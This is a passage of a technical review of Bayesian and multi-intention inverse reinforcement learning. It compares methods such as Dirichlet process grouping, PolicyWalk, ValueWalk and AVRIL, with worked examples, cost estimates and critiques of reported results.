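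A new demonstration can fit an existing group's reward or one of its own. Choi and Kim first find the reward that best explains the new demonstration alone, then take a weighted average of this reward and the existing groups' rewards. Each existing reward's weight is the group's size times the probability of the demonstration under that reward. The new reward's weight is $\alpha$ times the probability of the demonstration under the new reward.

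In the corridor, suppose the person who went to the silver twice arrives after the other five. "Both metals" gets a weight of 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, "silver only" gets 1 × 0.54, and "gold only" gets almost nothing. The average reward is 1 for silver and 0.41 for gold. A robot in cell 4 that acts on this average walks to the silver, which is worth 0.81 from there, instead of taking the gold next to it. If the robot could average over only the two existing groups, it would settle on "both metals" and take the gold, and someone who wants only silver would lose 0.81.

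### The gridworld and the highway

Choi and Kim compared their Dirichlet process method with EM and with separate Bayesian IRL on each demonstration. In an 8 × 8 gridworld, they drew three random rewards over sixteen square regions and recorded demonstrations of 40 steps. With few demonstrations per reward, neither grouping method did much better than separate inference, because there was too little data to group reliably. With more demonstrations both did better, and the Dirichlet process method did significantly better than EM whether they allowed EM three, six or nine groups.

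They also simulated a highway with three drivers. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right, and the third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver provided three demonstrations. The table gives averages over ten data sets for the expected value difference (0 is perfect) and the F-score, which measures agreement with the true grouping (1 is perfect).

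| Method | Value difference | F-score | Groups found | Value difference, new drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian IRL | 0.52 | – | – | 0.41 |
| EM, up to 3 groups | 4.53 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, up to 6 groups | 0.89 | 0.96 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 0.98 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 0.99 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when Choi and Kim gave it the correct number of groups, three. It often merged two drivers and could not separate them again, whereas extra groups gave it more chances to find all three. With up to six groups, it sorted the drives almost perfectly but still had a larger value difference than separate inference, which does no grouping. That comparison is uncertain because the value difference of 0.89 has a standard error of 0.57.

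Choi and Kim also grouped twelve recordings of four people playing a Mario game. Their method put one of the coin collector's recordings with the expert player's and split the enemy killer's recordings between two groups. The learned rewards matched the playing styles. For example, the reward learned for the coin collector was 1.00 for collecting a coin and −0.81 for killing an enemy.

### Sorting onions

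Arora and colleagues replace the Bayesian model with maximum entropy IRL, which finds the most random behaviour that matches the expert's feature totals. They add a term that favours low entropy in the group sizes. Two equal groups have an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split has 0.33 and a single group has 0, so the method tends to use few groups unless the demonstrations clearly differ. They use gradient methods to fit the groups and rewards jointly.

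Their test was the onion-sorting task, where workers either pick up and inspect each onion, or roll many onions at once and pick out the bad ones, which is faster but less accurate. The 2020 experiments were in simulation. In a later version, *Min-Max Entropy Inverse RL of Multiple Tasks*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee used videos of people sorting onions and ran the learned policies on a real robot arm.

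With simulated demonstrations, the method found the two groups in most runs and merged them in a few. The Dirichlet process method usually found three groups. For 96 demonstrations, the Dirichlet process method took 12 seconds, the maximum entropy method 49 and EM 265.

In the robot test, each policy sorted 24 onions, half of them blemished. The human-style inspection policy put seven blemished onions in the bin and no good ones. The maximum entropy and Dirichlet process versions put in the same seven, but the first added one good onion and the second added three, a difference of only two onions. For rolling, both methods matched the expert exactly. Even the better inspection policy had some wrong weights, which sometimes made the robot repeatedly pick up a blemished onion and put it back without inspecting it.

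### Grouping without planning

EM has to plan for every group in every round, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes it as limited to discrete states and small sets of features. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that avoids planning. If an expert's policy is optimal, no small adjustment to it can increase the return, so the gradient of the return is zero. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this gradient is the same weighted sum of the features' own gradients. The algorithm estimates the features' gradients from the demonstrations and looks for weights that bring the sum close to zero, allowing for the uncertainty in the estimates.

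An EM procedure then groups the experts by reward. It still requires the number of groups and the identity of the expert who produced each demonstration. On a puddle grid with up to 100 demonstrations per expert, it took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 61 to 93 seconds for the older EM method, and grouped the experts more accurately.

Some experts on this grid avoided the puddle by going up and others by going down. The two routes were equally good under the same reward, and the method correctly grouped these experts together. It could not recover the right reward from the demonstrations of the expert who always went up alone, but it could once it added those of the expert who always went down.

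Ramponi and colleagues also applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts to find out why people repost. One of the three groups consisted of a bot, a company and two HR managers, and its inferred reward strongly favoured popular posts. The grouping looks plausible, but nobody knows the true rewards of these accounts.

### When different rewards produce similar behaviour

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) built on Choi and Kim's model in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. They used a 10 × 10 grid containing coloured objects, where the reward depends on the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects. One type of expert liked red and disliked blue, and the other had the opposite preferences. Each type provided ten demonstrations of 20 steps.

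Katupilla and Lakshminath scored the sampler's grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings by whether they put each pair of demonstrations together or apart. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0. After 500 passes through the data, the sampler found both groups and scored 1.000. That result may depend on the run, because a separate test with the same settings and 300 passes found three groups and scored 0.458. They conclude that the sampler needs more passes, but in the main run it had already settled on two groups after about 250 passes.

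They then added a third type, who liked black and disliked green, and the index fell to 0.58. The grid contained no blue objects, so the experts who liked blue could only avoid red, and their paths overlapped with those of the experts who liked black. Only one of twenty other random grids contained all three favourite colours. The index there was 0.48, and the sampler kept merging the blue and black types on that grid too. Changing $\alpha$ did not help on the original grid. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the problem to how similarly the types behave, which depends on where the objects are as well as on their colours.

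Differences in how carefully people choose can also make the groups hard to tell apart. From cell 3 of the corridor, a careless gold-seeker with $c = 1$ steps right 54% of the time, and a careful person who wants both metals does so 50% of the time. A model that uses the same $c$ for everyone can misclassify carelessness as a different preference. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, therefore estimate a set of rewards and a set of randomness levels, and allow any reward to be paired with any level. In their simulations, this predicted new behaviour better than a model with the same number of groups but only one level of randomness.

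Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in a known environment where every state is reachable from every other, the distribution of long enough demonstrations determines the groups. To prove this, they fix the scale of the rewards and rule out potential shaping. With $K$ rewards, $H$ levels of randomness and $|S|$ states, $2KH|S| - 1$ steps are enough. For two rewards and two levels on their 80-cell grid, this comes to 639 steps. Shorter demonstrations may also be enough. When each had only ten steps, though, adding more demonstrations improved the rewards but barely helped the grouping.

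Even long demonstrations may fit more than one reward. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) studies the case where several intentions share some of the demonstrations, so the shared ones cannot be correctly assigned to a single group.

### Correct groups with wrong rewards

An algorithm can group demonstrations correctly even if the rewards it infers are quite inaccurate, because each demonstration only has to be more probable under its own group's reward than under the others. Suppose the algorithm infers that gold-seekers value gold at 1 and silver at 0.9, and that silver-seekers value them the other way round. A recording of two walks to the gold is then about nine times as probable under the gold-seekers' reward, so the algorithm will usually group it correctly. But under that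 reward, silver is worth 0.9 to a gold-seeker in cell 2 and walking to the gold is worth only 0.81. A robot serving the gold-seeker therefore takes the silver, so the gold-seeker loses the full 0.81.

Katupilla and Lakshminath's perfect grouping of two expert types seems to be a case like this. They report that the sampler "accurately recovered" the weights for red and blue and gave the other 14 features weights near zero. Yet they also report a weight error of 1.355, which they describe as the average distance between each true weight vector and the nearest recovered one after normalisation. If normalisation gives both vectors length 1, the distance $d$ between them determines the cosine of the angle between them:

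$$\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{d^2}{2} = 1 - \frac{1.355^2}{2} \approx 0.08$$

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In 16 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.2, positive or negative, so 0.08 is no better than chance. If red and blue have equal and opposite true weights, a recovered vector with the right sign for red and zeros everywhere else would have an error of 0.77. The error of 1.355 is therefore hard to reconcile with accurate recovery, unless the calculation differed from its description.

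The baseline, which fits a single reward to all the demonstrations, had an error of 1.194 (a cosine of about 0.29), smaller than the grouped rewards' error. Katupilla and Lakshminath point out that the two errors measure different things, because they compared the baseline only with the closer of the two true rewards. If the true rewards are exact opposites, averaging over both would raise the baseline's error to about 1.40. On that fairer comparison the grouped rewards are slightly better, but both errors are close to 1.41, the error for a reward vector at right angles to the true one.

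The sampler's small steps could explain the poor weights. A new group starts with random weights that have a standard deviation of 1, and each proposal changes them by about 0.01. With one proposal per pass, a weight that the data do not constrain would drift by only about 0.2 in 500 passes, so it would stay near its starting value. Some wrong weights may not affect behaviour. An expected value difference would show whether they do, but Katupilla and Lakshminath report only the grouping, the weight error and the running time.

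When Katupilla and Lakshminath tried to speed up the sampler, they saw the opposite pattern, in which the grouping became much less accurate but the weight error hardly changed. They divided the demonstrations among several processors and merged the results after each pass. With eight processors, 100 passes took 8.6 seconds instead of 41.2, but the adjusted Rand index fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor updates its own copy of a group's reward, and the merging step treats two copies as the same group only if their weights agree to within a millionth. A single accepted update is enough to break that agreement and split one group into several. They suggest letting one process update all the rewards, but have not tested this.

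The weight error stayed between 1.15 and 1.37, which is poor, yet they take its stability as evidence that each worker infers rewards accurately. The run with the best grouping score, 0.905, had the largest error. Extra groups can also lower this error by chance, because each true reward has more recovered rewards to match. Snoswell and colleagues propose a better way to score several rewards at once, which extends the expected value difference and finds the pairing of learned and true rewards with the smallest total difference.

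Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide clearer evidence because they separate the problem of grouping demonstrations from that of learning rewards. They group demonstrations by similarity of behaviour, without using rewards, and then learn a reward for each group. On three simulated robots (Pusher, Hopper and HalfCheetah), the grouping was perfect. They compared the learned rewards with the true ones using the EPIC distance, which ignores rescaling and potential shaping, and is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. The distances ranged from 0.34 to 0.72, depending on the robot and the reward-learning algorithm. For Hopper, the distance was 0.56 with one algorithm and 0.72 with another, although both used the same perfect groups.

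## Why is Bayesian inference over rewards so expensive?

Demonstrations give evidence about a reward function only through its Q-values, which an algorithm has to compute by planning. Checking how well one candidate reward explains a single recorded step can therefore mean solving the whole decision problem. Bayesian methods do this for thousands of candidates, because they map out all the plausible rewards instead of looking for one good one. The amount of computation grows with the number of states, unknown rewards and tasks.

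### Planning for every proposal

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. It takes a random walk through the space of rewards, following rules that make it visit each reward, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability:

1. Start with a random reward for each state, rounded to a grid with spacing $\delta$, and find the optimal policy.
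2. Propose a neighbouring point on the grid, which changes one state's reward by $\delta$.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's own choice, the policy is no longer optimal. In that case, find the new optimal policy and its Q-values by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions.
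5. Accept the proposal with probability $\min(1, P_{\text{new}}/P_{\text{old}})$, where each $P$ is a posterior probability. Otherwise keep the old reward. Return to step 2.

Step 5 uses only a ratio, so the algorithm never adds up probabilities over all possible reward functions. But it needs the optimal Q-values for every proposal.

Katupilla and Lakshminath use a grid with 100 states and 4 actions. One round of Bellman updates (a backup) recomputes 400 Q-values, each a sum over 100 possible next states, so it takes 40,000 multiplications. They run 100 backups for each reward, or 4 million multiplications. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis drew 10,000 samples when they tested PolicyWalk. At 4 million multiplications per sample, that many samples would take 40 billion multiplications, or 40 seconds on a processor that does a billion per second.

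PolicyWalk often needs less computation than this. While the policy stays the same, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so an algorithm that stores the right matrix can update them with about as much computation as one backup. When the policy does change, the new one is usually similar, so policy iteration needs only a few steps from the old one. Both shortcuts depend on the reward changing only slightly.

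### More states

Suppose a robot's state consists of the angles and speeds of three joints. Cutting each of these six quantities into ten bins gives a million states, even though an angle bin is 36 degrees wide for a joint that turns all the way round. With four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has $4 \times 10^{12}$ entries. At a billion multiplications per second, the 100 backups for a single proposed reward function take more than four and a half days.

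If each action can lead to only ten different states, storing only the nonzero transition probabilities cuts the time to four seconds per proposal, or about eleven hours for 10,000 proposals. But a fourth joint adds another angle and another speed, which multiplies the number of states by 100 and increases the total time from eleven hours to 46 days.

Without a table, the usual way to find Q-values is reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns them by trial and error. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) notes that training a deep Q-network, a standard method of this kind, easily takes hours. At two hours each, 10,000 proposals would take 2.3 years. Training also isn't guaranteed to find the optimal Q-values, so an unlucky run can make a good reward look implausible.

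Extra computers give a limited speedup because each proposal starts from the outcome of the previous one. Researchers can run several chains in parallel, but each chain must first reach the plausible rewards on its own. Chan and van der Schaar left the older Bayesian methods out of their experiments because thousands of training runs in a row were impractical, even though a network trained in minutes. For the same reason, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) uses 6 × 6 grids with four features for its comparison with Bayesian IRL.

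Sampling takes much less computation if the likelihood doesn't require planning. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) describes a method that bases the likelihood on preferences between demonstrations and draws tens of thousands of reward functions in minutes on a laptop.

### More unknown rewards

MCMC also needs more proposals when there are more rewards to infer. Suppose the posterior for each reward is an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the sampler proposes to change every reward at once by a random amount of about 1. It accepts about 70% of its proposals with one reward, but only about one in 400,000 with 100 rewards, because the small losses in probability multiply. *Log-concave sampling* (2018) notes that with very large steps, the acceptance probability may in the worst case fall exponentially with the number of dimensions.

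Smaller steps solve this but slow the walk down. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) derives the standard advice, which is to shrink the steps in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ unknowns and to accept about a quarter of the proposals. The number of proposals needed to explore the posterior then grows linearly with $d$. With 100 rewards, the best step is about 0.24 standard deviations, and a reward takes about 75 proposals to drift by one standard deviation.

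PolicyWalk is even slower because it changes one state's reward at a time. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a reward needs about 100 accepted moves to drift by 1, since a random walk often reverses direction. With 100 states, PolicyWalk selects each reward about once in 100 proposals, so drifting by 1 takes about 10,000 proposals. A larger $\delta$ would speed this up, but it would also change the optimal policy more often and lose the computational advantage of small steps.

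*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) timed three samplers on square grids. The table gives the seconds each took per effective sample. An effective sample carries as much information as one independent draw from the posterior. A random walk may need many steps to produce one, because neighbouring steps are similar.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
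|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

PolicyWalk-HMC replaces the random steps with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the posterior to propose rewards that are far from the current sample but still plausible. ValueWalk makes proposals the same way but avoids planning by sampling Q-values instead of rewards. Better proposals hardly matter on nine states, but on a 12 × 12 grid (144 states) they make the sampler 13 times faster, and avoiding planning makes it another 24 times faster. The original PolicyWalk would take nearly three days to produce 1,000 effective samples on this grid.

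Inference takes more computation in active learning, where the algorithm chooses which demonstration to ask for next. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still used PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals in one environment, and restarted the sampling from scratch at every step.

### Getting stuck

A chain can also give wrong answers because it never reaches some of the plausible rewards. Ramachandran and Amir say the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks. Suppose we know that a walker in the five-cell corridor values gold at 1, and our prior puts almost all its probability on her valuing silver at either about 0 or about 1. After one walk from cell 3 to the gold, the correct posterior is 0.63 for "gold only" and 0.37 for "both metals". A chain that starts at "gold only" and changes the value of silver by 0.1 at a time has to cross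 the improbable values in between to reach "both metals". If it never does, the estimated probability of "gold only" will be 1.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that PolicyWalk's performance depended most on its starting point. They started their version from the solution of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it improved on that solution consistently but only slightly. Starting from a random draw from the prior generally gave worse results. They say that 10,000 samples were enough for convergence and attribute the weak performance to a restrictive prior. But a chain that has converged should not depend on where it started, so theirs may have been stuck.

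Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler may have had the same trouble. After 300 passes, it gave the same wrong grouping for three settings of $\alpha$ and three step sizes. They attribute this to an intermediate peak, but all these runs used the same random seed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with different seeds.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk converges quickly if the prior is uniform and the rewards are small enough. With $N$ states and every reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps.

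The proof uses a general result about random walks on a grid, which gives a bound proportional to

$$N^2\, R_{\max}^2\, L^2\, e^{2\beta} \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2\,c\,N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

$L$ limits how steeply the logarithm of the posterior can change, and $\beta$ limits how far the posterior's shape departs from a single peak. If $R_{\max}$ shrinks as $1/N$, the product $R_{\max} L$ stays constant because $L$ grows in proportion to $N$. $\beta$ also stays constant, so only $N^2$ remains. The formula for $\beta$ implicitly assumes about as many recorded steps as states, and the result also requires $c$ and $\gamma$ to stay fixed as $N$ grows.

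The constant can be enormous. With $c = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1/N$, $\beta$ is 20 and $e^{2\beta}$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$. This is an upper limit, and the chain may converge much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Shrinking the rewards also weakens the evidence. With the same numbers, the log-likelihoods of any two rewards differ by at most 20, no matter how large the problem is and how many steps we record along with it. Normally, more data would let us distinguish the rewards more sharply.

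Scaling the rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, so Ramachandran and Amir argue that small rewards are no real restriction, because one can scale them back up afterwards. But a Boltzmann-rational expert makes more mistakes when the rewards are smaller. At $c = 10$, the gold-seeker steps right from cell 3 with probability 0.85. If we divide her rewards by 100, as the theorem would require for a world with 100 states, that falls to 0.504. To describe the same person, we would have to multiply $c$ by 100. Then $\beta$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the bound grows exponentially.

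The theorem's result is also a number of chain steps, and some of those steps include planning. Chan and van der Schaar add that the theorem does not apply to infinite state spaces. For the robot with a million states, even the favourable $N^2$ is $10^{12}$ steps.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on problems with 10 to 1,000 states, where it produced substantially better rewards and policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. They checked the accuracy of the posterior only on small problems, such as one with 16 states.

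### More tasks

With several tasks, each draw in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's guess-and-check algorithm must suit every task at once. In the earlier example with twenty tasks, this happened once in $10^{20}$ draws, so nearly all the weight falls on the least bad draw.

This collapse comes from the algorithm, and the hierarchical model doesn't require it. Once we fix the population $\psi$, the tasks are independent, so we can estimate the probability of all the demonstrations in two ways:

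$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \prod_{m=1}^{M} p_m^{(k)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \prod_{m=1}^{M} \left( \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_m^{(k)} \right)$$

Here $p_m^{(k)}$ is the probability of task $m$'s demonstration under the $k$th reward drawn for that task. Both expressions have the same expected value, but the left one needs a single draw that suits every task, while the right one needs only a suitable draw for each task separately. If one random reward in ten suits any given task, then 100 draws for each of twenty tasks, or 2,000 in total, have over a 99.9% chance of including at least one suitable reward for every task.

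The population is also unknown, so a sampler can alternate between updating each task's reward with the population held fixed and updating the population with the rewards held fixed. Updating the rewards requires planning for every task. Updating the population requires no planning, because the demonstrations depend on the population only through the rewards.

The computation required is therefore proportional to the number of tasks instead of exponential in it. On the 100-state grid, 10,000 rounds take about 13 minutes with twenty tasks and 11 hours with a thousand, at our billion multiplications per second. If each plan is a two-hour training run, twenty tasks take 46 years. Twenty computers working in parallel would bring the wait back to 2.3 years, but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

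Since the tasks share their dynamics, an algorithm could also plan once for each reward in a common pool and test that reward against every task. This works only if the pool contains a good fit for each task. If a reward has ten components and each must fall in the right tenth of its range, only one random draw in $10^{10}$ will fit.

Unlabelled demonstrations require more planning. Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler compares each demonstration with the existing groups' rewards and with a new candidate reward. If it draws a new candidate every time, it has to plan for about 22 new rewards per pass with 20 demonstrations and two groups, or about 11,000 over the 500 passes of their main run, which took 134 seconds.

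### What a faster computer would not fix

An infinitely fast computer could plan for any reward in any finite world, for any number of tasks, and run the chain until it had visited every peak of the posterior. Greater speed would not fix a reward model that leaves out what the expert cares about. For example, if the only feature in the corridor is "stepped onto metal", even the exact posterior cannot distinguish a gold-seeker from a silver-seeker.

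Linear rewards are a modelling choice in the older Bayesian methods, and PolicyWalk can give every state its own reward. Chan and van der Schaar nevertheless list linearity among those methods' drawbacks, along with finite state spaces and repeated planning. Using features reduces what the sampler has to explore, which in Katupilla and Lakshminath's case is 16 weights per group instead of 100 rewards. Planning still takes just as much computation, and somebody has to design the features, which Gleave and Habryka warn may be most of the work. They describe hand-made features and known dynamics as limitations of the original maximum causal entropy algorithm, which isn't Bayesian, so neither problem is specific to Bayesian inference.

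Unknown dynamics are partly a computational problem. A Bayesian method can infer the transition probabilities along with the rewards, and Bajgar and colleagues describe a version of ValueWalk that does this. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis observe that maintaining a posterior over the dynamics is often not hard, but finding the best policy under that uncertainty is harder.

In 2018, Gleave and Habryka wrote that no existing Bayesian IRL method scaled to complex environments with high-dimensional, continuous states, such as those in robotics. They judged inference in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's hierarchical model intractable even for finite problems of moderate size. Single-task methods have since scaled further. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) infers an approximate posterior over rewards from the raw pixels of two Atari games.

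## Can the posterior be approximated without repeated planning?

The posterior over a single reward function can be approximated without repeated planning. The methods that have scaled furthest sample or fit Q-values instead of rewards, because computing a reward from Q-values takes one step of arithmetic, while computing Q-values from a reward takes a full planning run. Older approximations either plan less often or replace the likelihood with one that takes less compute, with different trade-offs.

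### Planning less, or borrowing other people's rewards

One option is to find only the most probable reward instead of the whole posterior. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), do this by gradient ascent, which takes far fewer steps than exploring the whole posterior. Each policy is optimal for a whole region of rewards, so their algorithm reuses policies and plans again only when the search leaves every region it has already visited. This reuse made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. The method does not estimate how uncertain the reward is.

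Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, still infer a posterior distribution but focus the inference on states similar to those the expert visited. Their algorithm converged substantially faster than the original and found solutions of the same quality. It suits large environments where the demonstrations cover only a small part of the state space. The posterior is little help in states unlike those demonstrated, such as when a road closure sends a commuter through an unfamiliar part of town.

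Nakata and Arai (2020), in *Mini-batch Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Dynamics*, study one reward function in $M$ environments with different dynamics. An ordinary sampler would have to plan in all $M$ environments for every proposed reward. Their sampler plans in a random subset of $N$ environments and scales up the evidence from those. On a small grid with eight different wind patterns, planning in one environment per proposal gave about the same expected value difference as planning in all eight. Each decision to accept or reject depends partly on which environments the sampler picks, so the samples only approximate the posterior. The saving doesn't carry over to multi-task IRL. Nakata and Arai can skip an environment because the others give evidence about the same reward, whereas skipping a task means that task's reward isn't updated.

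The likelihood itself can also come from examples. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, assume that we already have demonstrations from several training tasks whose rewards we know. In medicine, for instance, doctors' notes may record the goal of a treatment. To judge how well a candidate reward $R$ explains a new step $(s,a)$, they look at what people with similar rewards did in similar situations:

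$$\hat{p}(s,a \mid R) = \sum_j w_j(R)\, K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)$$

The function $K$ is large when the new step resembles the training step $(s_j,a_j)$. The weight $w_j(R)$ is large when $R$ is close to the reward behind that training step, and the weights add up to 1. The formula contains no Q-values, so sampling requires no planning.

This works only if the training rewards are close enough together. Suppose we have equal numbers of steps from cell 2 of the corridor by a gold-seeker and a silver-seeker, with $c = 10$. The gold-seeker almost always walks on towards the gold, and the silver-seeker does so by mistake 13% of the time. The reward of someone who wants both metals is equally far from the other two rewards, so we would estimate that this person walks on towards the gold 56% of the time, the average of the two rates, when the correct figure is 13%.

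Mandyam and colleagues prove that their posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the expert's behaviour if the training rewards cover the space of possible rewards and the data grow without limit. Their experiments used two to four training rewards. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 unknown rewards, the estimate put the highest reward in the correct corner but was wrong in some other states. For a simulated sepsis patient described by 46 measurements, they first compressed each state and treatment into three features.

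### From Q-values back to rewards

Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward directly:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Consider a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always succeed. The only reward is 1 for staying in B, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If we start from zero and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, we need 44 rounds to get within 1% of that. Going the other way takes one subtraction per action:

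| Action | Q-value | 0.9 × best Q-value in the next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Switch from B to A | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

For any Q-values, the subtraction gives a reward function for which they satisfy the Bellman equation. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one solution for each reward function. Q-values and reward functions therefore correspond one to one, so a sampler can explore Q-values without missing any rewards.

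Suppose the sampler proposes raising the Q-value of staying in A from 8.1 to 8.6. The reward for staying in A becomes 8.6 − 8.1 = 0.5, and the other three rewards don't change. If the only recorded step is a switch from A to B, and $c = 1$, the probability of that step falls from 0.71 to 0.60. If the prior for each reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the prior density is multiplied by 0.88. Together they reduce the posterior density to 74% of its old value, so a Metropolis sampler would accept the proposal with probability 0.74.

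On the 100-state grid from the previous section, the step from Q-values to rewards takes about 40,000 multiplications, compared with 4 million for planning.

### ValueWalk

ValueWalk, the sampler Bajgar and colleagues built on this idea in 2024, moves through the space of Q-values and computes the rewards along the way. It uses the Q-values for the likelihood and the rewards for the prior.

The prior needs a correction because equal steps in Q-values are not equal steps in rewards. In the two-state world, raising the Q-value of staying in B by 1 raises the reward for staying there by only 0.1, since the same Q-value also appears in the discounted future. The correction is a determinant, which measures how much a small region of Q-values shrinks when we convert it to rewards:

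$$p_Q(Q) = p_R(R)\, \det(I - \gamma \bar{P})$$

$p_R$ is the prior density of the rewards, and $p_Q$ is the matching density of the Q-values. The matrix $\bar{P}$ gives the probability of moving from each state-action pair to each next pair when the agent takes the best action in the next state. In the example the determinant is 0.1. It would be 0.01 if staying were best in both states, and 0.19 if switching were best in both.

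The determinant changes only when the best actions change, so ValueWalk can store it between steps. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples. This makes sense if the demonstrations determine which actions are best, because the determinant is then a constant factor and has no effect on the posterior. Leaving it out could matter more with little data. In the two-state world, it would multiply the odds of "stay in both" against "switch in both" by 19.

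Small random steps also explore Q-values poorly, because changing one Q-value can change several rewards. For example, if the Q-value of staying in B rises from 10 to 11, the reward for switching from A to B falls from 0 to −0.9. ValueWalk therefore uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current Q-values as the position of a ball on a surface whose valleys are the most probable regions. The sampler gives the ball a random push, simulates its path using the gradient, and proposes the point where it ends up. ValueWalk uses the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version that stops the simulation when the path starts to double back. The gradient is easy to compute because the reward is a simple formula in the Q-values. ValueWalk replaces the maximum in that formula with a smooth approximation.

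On a 3 × 3 grid, ValueWalk's samples showed no statistically significant difference from those of PolicyWalk, the original planning-based sampler, for any of the nine rewards. ValueWalk's speedup, which reached about 320-fold on the 144-state grid, therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

When the states are continuous, ValueWalk samples the weights of a neural network that outputs Q-values, and the calculation is no longer exact. The method evaluates the prior only at a chosen set of states and actions, omits the determinant, and may have to estimate the value of the next state from a single recorded transition.

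Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. It reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, a method described below. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL, even though ValueWalk's largest network had only two layers of 24 units. Avoiding planning reduces the computation per sample, but MCMC still needs thousands of samples.

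### AVRIL: many rewards, one Q-function

Variational inference avoids sampling during training. We choose a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjust their means and widths to fit the posterior as closely as possible. But to apply this directly to rewards, we would need to know how the Q-values change with the rewards, which again requires repeated planning.

Chan and van der Schaar avoid this in AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning) by training two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, which define a distribution $q$. The other outputs a single set of Q-values. For each recorded step $(s,a)$ followed by $(s',a')$, training tries to maximise

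$$\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R(s,a)) \,\|\, p(R(s,a))\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The first term favours Q-values that make the expert's action probable under the Boltzmann policy $\pi_Q$. The second penalises reward distributions that differ from the prior $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The third ties the networks together by favouring Q-values that imply rewards probable under $q$. The researcher chooses the strength of this tie, $\lambda$.

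There is only one set of Q-values, so each recorded step gives one computed reward, and the third term pulls the distribution towards it. Suppose the prior has variance 1 and the mean of $q$ already equals the computed reward. The best variance for $q$ is then $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 0.5, whether we have recorded the step once or a thousand times. If $\lambda$ is 1 or more, the best variance is zero, and the distribution collapses to a point. The apparent uncertainty therefore depends heavily on $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the evidence.

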